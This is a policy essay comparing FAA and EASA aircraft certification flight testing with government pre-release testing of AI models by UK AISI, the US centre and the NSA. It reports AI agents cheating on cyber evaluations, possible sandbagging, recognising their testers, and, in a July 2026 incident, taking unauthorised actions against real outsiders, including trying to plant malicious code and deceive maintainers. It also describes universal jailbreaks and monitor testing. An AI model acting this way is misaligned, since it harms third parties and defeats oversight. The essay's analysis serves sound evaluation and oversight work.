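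The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or set a deadline for officials to answer a developer. Officials share results with developers only "as appropriate", and a developer that does not know the standard or the evidence can do little to challenge the decision.

In EASA's terms, the benchmark measures part of an item's severity, because it estimates how dangerous a model could be in one field. It does not account for novelty, complexity or the developer's record. That may be enough for a first filter, but two models with the same score would get the same label even if only one developer had a long history of weak safeguards.

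The unpublished framework seems to add further conditions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to people briefed on White House meetings in August, the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define the last two conditions. Excluding open models, which anyone can download and run, is hard to defend on grounds of risk alone, because a company can restrict access to a closed model after release but cannot recall copies of an open one.

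A developer can decline to share a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that being labelled a covered model "isn't voluntary at all". If a developer withheld a model until release, the NSA would presumably have to wait and test the public version. The label could still matter then, because Wilson Sonsini considers covered models strong candidates for export controls.

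### Which models and which risks

Every new airliner needs a type certificate, so the FAA and EASA know about all the projects they must choose from. AI developers decide which of their models to offer for testing before release. Axios reported that officials at the August meetings encouraged developers to share models as close to public release as possible. Its sources also expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported later that month that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government is seeing the models it would have chosen itself.

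Once a government institute has a model, it has more freedom to choose what to test. UK AISI focuses mainly on cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. In 2025 the Commerce Department gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the national security threats the US centre looks for. Both bodies seem to start with the harms that could be most severe, much as the FAA starts with findings that are critical to safety.

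The US centre can also change its tests quickly. In an announcement quoted by Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, NIST said it had drafted the May 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to respond rapidly to advances in AI. The FAA has less freedom. Once it has agreed with an applicant which rules apply, it imposes new policy only when it needs to address an unsafe feature that it has already made other projects correct. The American AI arrangement suits a technology that changes every few months, but AI developers, unlike aircraft manufacturers, have no fixed list of requirements to prepare for.

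### One agency as author and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert body to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres do not depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that this would take extra time and resources but considers the burden manageable.

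The FAA also does both jobs, writing airworthiness rules and deciding whether aircraft comply with them. But its rules are public, and it normally invites public comment even on a special condition for a single aircraft. An applicant that thinks the FAA has misread a rule can point to the text. The federation's criticism is therefore stronger against a secret standard than against the NSA's double role. The assessors it proposes would also be more independent of the developers than of the government, because they work under Pentagon contracts and the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

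There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. Its tasks might reveal software vulnerabilities the NSA knows about or methods it uses. If the tasks were public, developers could train models on them, which would make the scores less informative. If the threshold were public, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it.

These arguments do not explain why the framework around the benchmark is also secret. The Next Web reported that the framework, unlike the benchmark, is not classified. Three AI labs had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but companies that officials did not invite to the August meetings could not find out what was in it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and noted that it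 was unclear which models it covered. The government could publish who reviews a model, how long they have and how a developer can object without revealing any test tasks.

### An illustration: EASA's questions applied to a model

No regulator classifies AI models using EASA's method, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can work unsupervised for several days, which none of the developer's earlier models could do. Officials have to classify one item, the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks.

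The item is novel because the developer has not had to safeguard a model like this before, and complex because the results of safeguard tests need a lot of interpretation. It is also reasonable to call it critical, since a serious failure could help someone attack a hospital or a power company. The developer's record is unknown because no regulator has rated it. The likelihood of a missed non-compliance is therefore high and the item falls into class 4, so officials would take part in a large number of tests. Even a routine update that was neither novel nor complex would be in class 3 because of the unknown record.

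The most important input missing for AI models is a requirement to test against. EASA estimates the chance that a failure to comply with a rule will go unnoticed, but tests of a model's safeguards have no pass mark.

AI also has no agreed line between critical and non-critical failures. Aviation engineers have established categories for hazardous and catastrophic aircraft failures. The nearest American equivalent for AI, the NSA's threshold, covers only cyber ability.

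The developer's record may be the easiest gap to fill. UK AISI and the US centre have tested several generations of models from the same companies. They could track how many serious weaknesses they found in each model, how quickly the company fixed them and whether its own testers had already noticed them. A developer with a good record might get lighter checks on routine updates.

Officials would also need the equivalent of a certification plan, listing the developer's safety claims and the test behind each one. Without a full list, they may not know what they have left unchecked. EASA can leave a class 1 item to the company because it has seen the whole programme and decided that this part carries little risk. UK AISI would depend on developers to provide such a list voluntarily. American officials may have more power. Wilson Sonsini notes that the president can still demand information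 from companies about commercial capabilities that affect national security. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require such information from AI developers, but Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary cooperation.

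## How FAA and EASA pilots fly certification tests

A new airliner can fly for years before a government pilot officially takes part in testing it. Boeing first flew the 777-9, the initial version of its new 777X, in January 2020, but FAA pilots did not begin certification flights until July 2024. The manufacturer's pilot is in command even on those flights. The FAA can also authorise people outside the agency to fly some of the official tests.

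### The company's own flights

Before flying a prototype, the manufacturer normally needs an experimental airworthiness certificate. Its pilots then test the aircraft step by step at different speeds, weights and altitudes, and its engineers change the design when something goes wrong. The results of these development flights are not part of certification. The company later flies to gather data to show compliance, and reports the results to the agency.

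Those data are useful only if the aircraft that flew matches the design the company wants approved. The FAA tells its staff to make sure the applicant controls the aircraft's configuration and records it for every flight. Data from flights before any official inspection may still be valid, but the applicant has to show that the aircraft was essentially the same as the one the FAA later inspected and that nobody made significant changes in between. A company with poor records may have to fly the tests again.

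FAA crews sometimes fly during development too, to get to know an unusual design or look for certification problems early. They do this under a letter of authorization, which permits a specific flight outside the normal certification programme.

When the company's report arrives, the FAA's flight test staff choose which tests their own pilot will repeat.

### Inspection and authorization

An FAA manufacturing inspector begins checking parts of the prototype against the drawings while the company is still building it. Just before the official flights, the inspector examines the complete aircraft and watches the company weigh it and demonstrate its systems on the ground. Only company staff operate the systems, and FAA staff may not do any mechanical work on the aircraft.

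The inspector stays involved once flying starts, and checks the ballast, among other jobs. Ballast is the weight that test crews load to move the aircraft's centre of gravity to the limits of its permitted range, where the aircraft may be hardest to control. If a weight is in the wrong place, the pilot may record good handling for a condition that nobody has tested. The FAA's pilot should not fly until the inspector has released the aircraft, and the pilot then makes the final decision to accept it.

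The FAA issues a Type Inspection Authorization (TIA), which lets official tests begin, once it has examined the technical data or has seen enough to think the aircraft will probably meet the rules. It can also issue the TIA in phases, so that each group of tests establishes basic safety before the next begins. A TIA means the FAA considers the design mature enough to test, but the agency can still reject the design afterwards.

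### Reviewing the risks

Each official test needs a risk review. Under the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), reviewers identify what could go wrong, estimate its likelihood and consequences, and decide on precautions. They rate the test as low risk if it is no more dangerous than normal flying, and as medium or high risk if it is more dangerous. A fourth rating, "avoid", means nobody may fly the test unless the reviewers can reduce the danger.

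A test's risk rating before any precautions determines who can approve the plan. The project's pilot or engineer may sign for a low-risk test. A medium-risk test needs approval from a flight safety officer, or from another pilot or engineer who did not help write the plan. A manager who will not be flying the test must sign for a high-risk one.

To find the lowest speed at which an airliner can leave the runway, the pilot raises the nose so far that the tail may scrape the ground. The company could fit a protective skid and start at a higher speed, working down gradually. Even with these precautions, the test would need a manager's signature if the reviewers had rated it high risk without them. An FAA manager must separately accept the remaining risk to the agency's crew.

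The same process covers official tests the FAA delegates. The agency can stop a test it thinks the crew is conducting unsafely, even when the company is following a risk process the FAA has accepted.

### Who sits where

The company trains the FAA pilots assigned to the project in its aircraft before they fly official tests. FAA (2005), an order on the duties and training of the agency's test crews, puts the company's pilot in command on an airliner. The FAA's pilot flies the test and chooses the seat that suits the test, normally the left seat for performance and handling. Either pilot can end a test at any time.

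An FAA pilot or an authorised designee must sit in a pilot's seat for any test that evaluates performance, flight characteristics, aircraft systems or the way pilots interact with the cockpit. For other tests, that pilot may watch from elsewhere in the cockpit. FAA flight test engineers help plan the tests and analyse the measurements.

A second group of FAA specialists looks at how airlines will use the aircraft. They help decide what training pilots need and which broken equipment an airline may fly with for a time. The group's pilots may also fly some of the tests. The FAA warns that if these specialists aren't involved early, an aircraft could receive a type certificate and still be unacceptable for airline service.

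### Pilots who fly for the FAA without working for it

The FAA can authorise a designated engineering representative, a private specialist with delegated authority, to fly certification tests. Some of these test pilots are consultants, and others work for the manufacturer. Unit members in an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) can also conduct official flight tests. FAA test pilots decide which tasks to delegate to an individual representative, who needs the same kind of authorisation for an official test as an FAA crew does.

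An "official flight test" is therefore a test under the FAA's authority, and it may have no FAA employee on board. Official flight hours can also be misleading, because they may include time when the company's pilot flies the aircraft while an FAA crew member carries out a required evaluation. They exclude flights to move the aircraft to a distant test site, even if an FAA pilot is at the controls.

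### When both test at once

Having the company fly first protects government crews from being the first to discover a dangerous fault, but it means flying many tests twice. The exception is concurrent testing, in which the company and the agency use the same flight.

The agency uses this only in cases where a manager considers it practical. Some are low-risk tests that will probably succeed, such as checks of new avionics. Others would be impractical to repeat, such as finding the lowest take-off speed, finding the lowest speed at which a pilot can keep control after an engine fails, or stopping a heavy aircraft with the maximum energy its brakes can absorb. A second stop would put a crew at risk again and use up another set of brakes, and might add little new information.

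The applicant cannot report results for a test it has not yet flown, but it must still show that the aircraft has flown before, is airworthy and is in a safe operating condition. The FAA must also complete its risk review and issue a Type Inspection Authorization (TIA).

Concurrent testing leaves the FAA without two separate results to compare, but it lets the FAA's pilot experience the first official attempt directly instead of reading the company's account of it. The loss is probably small for a maximum-energy stop, where the instruments measure most of what matters. A second flight would be more useful where the result depends on a pilot's opinion.

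### From the flights to the finding

FAA flight test staff analyse the data and prepare the Type Inspection Report, which also records the certification flight time. If they find that something breaks a rule, the agency tells the applicant in writing which one. The applicant must resolve every problem before receiving a certificate. The test pilot and FAA engineers must also agree on the operating limits and emergency procedures in the flight manual.

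The last stages of certification can take some time. By 18 September 2026, Boeing had finished flight testing the 737 MAX 10 but still had to send the FAA a few documents before the agency reviewed the whole package (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing CEO Says MAX 10 Certification Coming 'Very Soon'*). The two sides then held their final certification meeting (Ostrower, *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10 for certification*), and Boeing (2026) announced that approval came in October. Even after a successful flight test, the FAA has to accept all the analysis and ground testing before it issues a certificate.

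### What a pilot can judge

Some airworthiness rules set numerical limits on handling. Section 25.143 of the FAA's rules for airliners, for example, limits the force a pilot may have to apply to the controls, which instruments can measure. The same section also requires that a pilot can move smoothly from one flight condition to another without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Instruments can record what the pilot did, but someone has to decide whether it took exceptional skill.

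Workload raises a similar problem. When the FAA sets the minimum crew, it has to consider how much work each pilot does, including navigating, communicating and monitoring systems. Engineers can count the steps in an emergency procedure, but they may not discover that a warning sounds just as the pilot needs to talk to air traffic control, or that two switches are easy to confuse in turbulence.

Test pilots can make these opinions more consistent by using the Cooper–Harper scale, which NASA published in 1969. The pilot decides first whether the aircraft is controllable, then whether they can do the task adequately with a tolerable workload, and finally whether the aircraft needs improvement. The answers lead to a rating from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Two pilots may still disagree, but the scale makes it easier to see where they disagree.

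A regulator's pilot also has some independence from the project. The company's pilots may have spent years learning to compensate for an awkward control, and their employer needs the certificate. An FAA pilot who has flown several manufacturers' aircraft is more likely to notice the awkwardness. This advantage is weaker when the official pilot is a designee employed by the manufacturer.

### What a pilot cannot see

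Test pilots are unusually skilled, and they generally know what failure is coming. An airline crew might meet the same failure late at night without warning. A test pilot can try to allow for this difference but cannot reproduce the surprise. Simulator sessions with ordinary airline crews can better show how long people take to understand a problem.

Flight tests also reveal very little about rare failures. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By a standard statistical rule, if an aircraft flies T hours without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/T per hour. The 300 hours of reliability flying required for an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine would show only that the failure rate was below one in 100 hours. To establish the required rate by flying alone,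 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 340 years without such a failure. Regulators therefore have to rely on engineering analysis, component tests and evidence from earlier designs.

A part can also fail under flight loads without the crew noticing. In August 2024, during scheduled maintenance on a 777-9 test aircraft, Boeing found that a thrust link, a part that helps hold the engine in place, had failed. It grounded its 777-9 test fleet until January 2025.

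A pilot may not know which software condition to test, either. If the company describes a function incompletely, even a skilled FAA crew can fly every item on the test plan without triggering the dangerous behaviour.

### European tests and foreign certificates

EASA's pilots also fly selected tests, but under different rules. A European prototype flies under a permit to fly, whose approved conditions limit how the crew may operate it. Part 21 divides flight tests into four categories and sets requirements for the crews. The most demanding category includes the first flights of a new type and flights that expand its range of speeds and altitudes.

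EASA has no direct equivalent of the FAA's Type Inspection Authorization. Its crews join as many tests as its level of involvement calls for, and company pilots fly the rest. Unlike designees in the United States, those pilots do not represent the regulator, so their company is formally responsible for the conclusions drawn from the tests they fly.

When the FAA and EASA validate each other's certificates, they normally concentrate on differences between their rules and on features they consider new or especially important to safety. FAA crews who fly a foreign aircraft for this purpose use a letter of authorization instead of a TIA. The agencies can also ask each other to inspect parts at distant suppliers.

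The weakness of validation is that the second authority may not examine an area that the first considers settled. A few flights by the second authority's pilots can help, particularly with handling and workload, but they cannot replace a full certification programme.

### Three authorities fly the 737 MAX

The test flights before the 737 MAX returned to service in 2020 were an unusually thorough version of this process. Regulators had grounded the aircraft after two crashes in which a faulty sensor reading caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing made the software compare two sensors and reduced its power to move the nose. The aircraft already had a type certificate, so the tests focused on these changes and the related crew procedures.

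On 28 June 2020 the FAA told Congress that its authorization board had finished reviewing Boeing's safety assessment. Certification flights in a 737 MAX 7 began the next day from Boeing Field in Seattle and took three days. FAA pilots and engineers evaluated manoeuvres and emergency procedures. EASA and Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, later made their own flights.

| Authority | Test flights | Date it allowed a return to service |
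|---|---|---|
| FAA | 29 June to 1 July 2020 | 18 November 2020 |
| Transport Canada | Last week of August 2020 | 20 January 2021 |
| EASA | Week of 7 September 2020 | 27 January 2021 |

Each authority took more than four months after its flights to let the aircraft return to service. They still had to review documents, and in September they worked with Brazil's regulator to assess pilot training in simulators near London. Simulators let crews practise failures too dangerous to create in the air. EASA's crews had already used one before flying the aircraft from Vancouver, a site chosen because of pandemic travel restrictions.

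The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, a former airline pilot, also flew the aircraft for about two hours on 30 September, as he had promised to do before approving its return. His flight may have reassured passengers, but the certification flights had ended almost three months earlier.

The three authorities differed on the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A faulty sensor can set it off, and the vibration can continue long after the crew has recognised the warning as false. Transport Canada and EASA allowed pilots to disconnect the shaker in that situation, but the FAA did not add this step to its procedure. Transport Canada argued that stopping the vibration would reduce workload. The counterargument is that pilots under pressure might disconnect the wrong device or lose a warning they later need.

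This disagreement suggests some value in having more than one regulator assess the same cockpit. Three teams with access to much the same evidence made different judgements about a distraction that any pilot could feel, and a review by the FAA alone would not have shown airlines that there was a choice to make. The disagreement does not show how much the flights contributed, because each authority also had simulator results and accident reports.

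### The 777X, one phase at a time

Boeing had hoped to begin the 777X's official tests much sooner. In May 2021, the FAA told the company that the aircraft was not ready for a TIA, citing immature technical data and a December 2020 incident in which a test aircraft's nose had moved without a command from the pilots. The FAA could withhold the TIA because the evidence did not yet justify starting official tests, without having to find that the finished design was unsafe.

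The FAA approved the first phase of tests in July 2024, and its pilots joined the first certification flight on 12 July. The thrust-link problem halted flying a month later. The FAA was still authorising new groups of tests more than a year after the official programme started, and the third phase did not begin until late 2025.

In the summer of 2026, Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-7 And -10 Certification Looms As 777-9 Tests Continue* described certification of the 777-9 as near completion. But Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing* reported that Boeing still did not know when it would test the plane for long routes far from an alternative airport.

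On 27 October, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the FAA had still not authorised the company to complete the 777X's certification flight tests, according to 东方财富网's *波音首席执行官表示：仍未获得美国联邦航空管理局（FAA）授权完成777X飞行测试认证* (2026), a brief Chinese news item. 金融界's *波音(BA.US)Q3电话会* (2026) reported from that day's investor call that Boeing still expected to deliver the first 777-9 in 2027. By November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* was describing certification as heading for another delay.

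The delays show how the FAA can influence a project without flying most of the tests. Boeing can keep flying its own development tests while it waits, but it cannot finish the official ones until the FAA is satisfied that the aircraft is ready for them. A delay does not necessarily mean the FAA has found a serious fault, since missing documents or late design changes could also hold up a phase.

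## How government institutes test AI models before release

Government testing of an AI model can take only a few days. UK AISI ran its most difficult cyber exercise on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on 17 November. By then, the FAA's official flight tests of the Boeing 777-9 had been under way for more than two years.

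The developer first tells the institute that a model is coming and gives it some form of access. The institute sets up tasks, tries to get the model's best performance, and tests the safeguards. It then reports to the developer and decides what to make public.

### Notice and access

The agreements are voluntary, so the developer largely controls how much notice the institute gets. Short notice matters less if the tests are ready. UK AISI spent five months building the exercise it used in November, so it must have started long before it had the model. The institute could also run several copies of the model at once, while an FAA pilot with one prototype has to fly one test at a time. The twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours each and could not have fitted into four days one after another.

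What the institute can learn depends on the kind of access it gets:

- **Ordinary queries.** The tester sends requests and reads the replies, as a customer would. This shows what the public version refuses to do.
- **Safeguards reduced or removed.** Developers train models to refuse some requests and add separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. With these protections off, the tester can measure what the model is able to do.
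- **Visible reasoning.** Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and customers may see only a summary. The full text can help a tester work out why a model failed, or whether it treated the task as a test.
- **Internal documents.** The developer's own test results and training records let a tester check the company's claims and look for gaps.
- **Weights.** These are the numbers that a model learns in training. A tester who can read them can study the model's internal workings, and one who can change them can find out how easily further training removes the safeguards.

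Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models promise independent evaluators "sufficient access", but nobody has settled what that means.

### The security cost of access

Every kind of access also creates a risk of leaks. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate these risks in a matrix. They rate a risk "high" if an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, "medium" if the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" if it contributes only indirectly.

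| Access | Nearest category in the matrix | Main security risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Query and inference | High for bypassing safeguards, medium for copying the model through its answers |
| Visible reasoning | Query and inference | The same ratings, although raw reasoning counts as a deeper level of access |
| Developer's test results | Evaluation data and results | High for accidental exposure, medium for helping someone bypass safeguards |
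| Training records | Training data | High for accidental exposure and for helping a rival reproduce the model's abilities |
| Reading the weights | Model internals (read) | High for theft and accidental exposure |
| Changing the weights | Model internals (write) | High for tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use and access that outlasts the test |
| Safeguards removed by the developer | None | Not rated separately |

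The empty category in the last row is a notable gap, because the institutes' cyber tests often use this kind of access. The matrix rates ordinary queries as high risk because an attacker might learn to get past the safeguards, but that reason doesn't apply to a model without safeguards. The main danger with such a model is probably that someone steals a tester's login and gets unrestricted access to it.

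Hurel and colleagues based their ratings on research, public incidents and consultations with experts, and they call the ratings indicative. The project, which Google supported, covers private evaluators but not government ones. A government institute might protect its systems better than a small testing firm, but it is also a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

The ratings help explain why a developer might let an institute query a model without filters but refuse to hand over the weights. The developer can cancel a login, but anyone who steals the weights can copy them indefinitely. As one control, Hurel and colleagues suggest an environment from which testers cannot export anything. An institute could then examine the weights without keeping a copy, but the developer would control the computers used for the government's tests.

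### Setting up the tasks

UK AISI measures models' cyber ability with two kinds of test. The simpler kind is a suite of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Many are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of data.

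The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The institute connects the model to software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to try next. A model that can do each step separately may still fail on a range because it loses track of what it has done or cannot recover from a mistake.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. According to a summary of UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also completed 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model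 could complete before April 2025.

The institute warned that the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The result therefore did not show whether the model could attack a well-protected company.

A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's figures.

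| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not completed | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. If a model succeeds three times in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones could easily be luck, and so could much of the apparent improvement from three successes to six. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because one success shows that a model can do the task.

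### Getting the model's best performance

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability, for instance by improving its instructions and tools, and they call this elicitation. One of their most important choices is when to stop the test.

Evaluators usually limit the text a model may process or the computing time it may use, which keeps tests affordable and easy to compare. These limits had little effect on results when models soon got stuck, because a larger budget mostly added to the cost. In an earlier study with the security firm Irregular, UK AISI found evidence that larger budgets do improve recent models' results on cyber tasks.

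UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026, argues more broadly that the limit affects how capable a model looks, how hard a task it can solve and how fast AI seems to be improving. The institute tried different budgets on seven benchmarks, and The Decoder reports that larger ones raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software development. Newer models benefited most, so evaluators who keep the same limit from year to year will tend to underestimate the newest models the most.

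In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. If the institute had stopped every run at $150, at least half of the model's twelve successes would have counted as failures, even though a criminal with a valuable target would have little reason to stop at that amount.

Some errors in test results come from the model's own behaviour. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can raise a score without showing the skill the task was meant to measure. A model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and the institute has tested ten methods of detecting this. In April 2026 the institute described an AI agent that had identified it by name from inside an isolated test environment, despite measures to prevent this. Unlike an airliner, a model might behave differently if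 it recognises who is testing it. Testers therefore have to read the record of what a model did as well as its score.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than its earlier ranges. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route for the model to find in the earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, so it didn't know whether there was a way through.

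UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short the one GPT-6 Astra run that did not finish. GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which is widely quoted but not typical, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

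The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve runs is also a much clearer result than three in ten. For the twelve runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate under these conditions starts at about 74%.

Several conditions favoured the models. According to the abstract of the technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public version. The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching for an intruder. It also had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate networks, which gave the models less to search but fewer ways in.

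Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute also made a configuration error, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

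The error matters less for comparing models, as long as all three had the same advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, still failed every time, although UK AISI accepts the model might have succeeded with a larger budget or different instructions.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he had expected the range to last much longer. The stopping test for an airliner's brakes stays useful after one aircraft passes it, because the next might fail. Once every new model completes a range, the institute can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, and needs another. Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models solved it the first time the institute used it.

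### When a test harms outsiders

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber exercise in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, set up to compare an old cyber range with a new one. Its investigators found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

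In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom refused the code. When the institute published its report, the investigation had found no resulting real-world harm, but the institute wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools; they had not escaped from an isolated environment. It had also turned off the developers' filters. Both choices were common practice and made the test a better measure of ability. The institute admits that it did not revisit the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

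In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. The error explains only part of what happened, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Misbehaviour occurred in 8% of the runs. For Mythos 5 alone, the figures imply nine runs out of 43, or about one in five. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often such a model would misbehave elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. The runs were also not fully independent, since later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online.

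The institute's general security monitoring detected the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute has since promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also planned an outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In the Zero Energy tests that November, the models had no internet access.

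The RUSI matrix would not have helped much, because Hurel and colleagues concentrate on people who misuse access and on human accidents, and mostly leave aside misbehaviour by the model itself. An AI equivalent of the FAA's risk reviews for flight tests would have to cover what a model could do to people who had not agreed to take part. UK AISI has since tested for this behaviour in simulations, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

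### Safeguard tests and the report to the developer

The institute tests safeguards by turning them back on and trying to defeat them. A successful method is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By July it was also testing the monitors that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaviour by their own AI agents.

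The institute gives its findings to the developer, who decides what to do about them. OpenAI describes a cycle for GPT-6 Astra in which people inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks and the company fixes them. The company also repeats old attacks on new versions to check that they no longer work. This is a sensible way to prevent faults from returning, but it leaves the developer to judge its own fixes.

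OpenAI and Anthropic gave examples of such repairs in September 2025. OpenAI said that CAISI, as the US centre was then called, had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day.

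Government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them, according to the company. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack, instead of blocking only the example the testers had found.

These cases are good evidence that government testing can improve a product, since the developers had little reason to invent faults in their own safeguards. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because companies chose which cases to describe and would be less likely to announce a finding they had ignored.

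It is less clear whether testing led OpenAI to change its safeguards for GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told the Guardian it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cyber requests after UK AISI had tested the earlier version. OpenAI also added more vetting for people who wanted broader access. It may have made these changes because of the test, but it may equally have planned them already.

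### What the public gets to read

In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI has continued to publish much of its work, including the account of its own failure in July 2026. But its reports often come too late to help anyone decide whether to use a new model. The Zero Energy results, for example, appeared on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI published its own safety documentation.

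The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but far fewer are public. Its best-known reports since it became CAISI in 2025 concern Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's. In a joint assessment published in July 2026, the centre and UK AISI found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. Such comparisons fit the centre's duty to assess foreign systems, but they provide much less information about the unreleased models that American companies are about to sell to the American public.

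There are legitimate reasons to withhold some results, as there are for keeping the NSA's benchmark secret. An attacker could learn from a detailed report how to defeat a safeguard, and developers are more likely to share an unfinished model if they trust the institute with commercial secrets. An institute could still disclose that it had tested a model, what kinds of access it had and for how long, and whether the developer had fixed the most serious problems.

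### What a tester and a pilot can see, demand and sign

| Step | Certification pilot | Government AI tester |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Sees the design data and the company's flight-test results | Sees what the developer agrees to share |
| Object tested | An aircraft that inspectors have checked against the design submitted for approval | Often a pre-release model with weaker safeguards than the public version |
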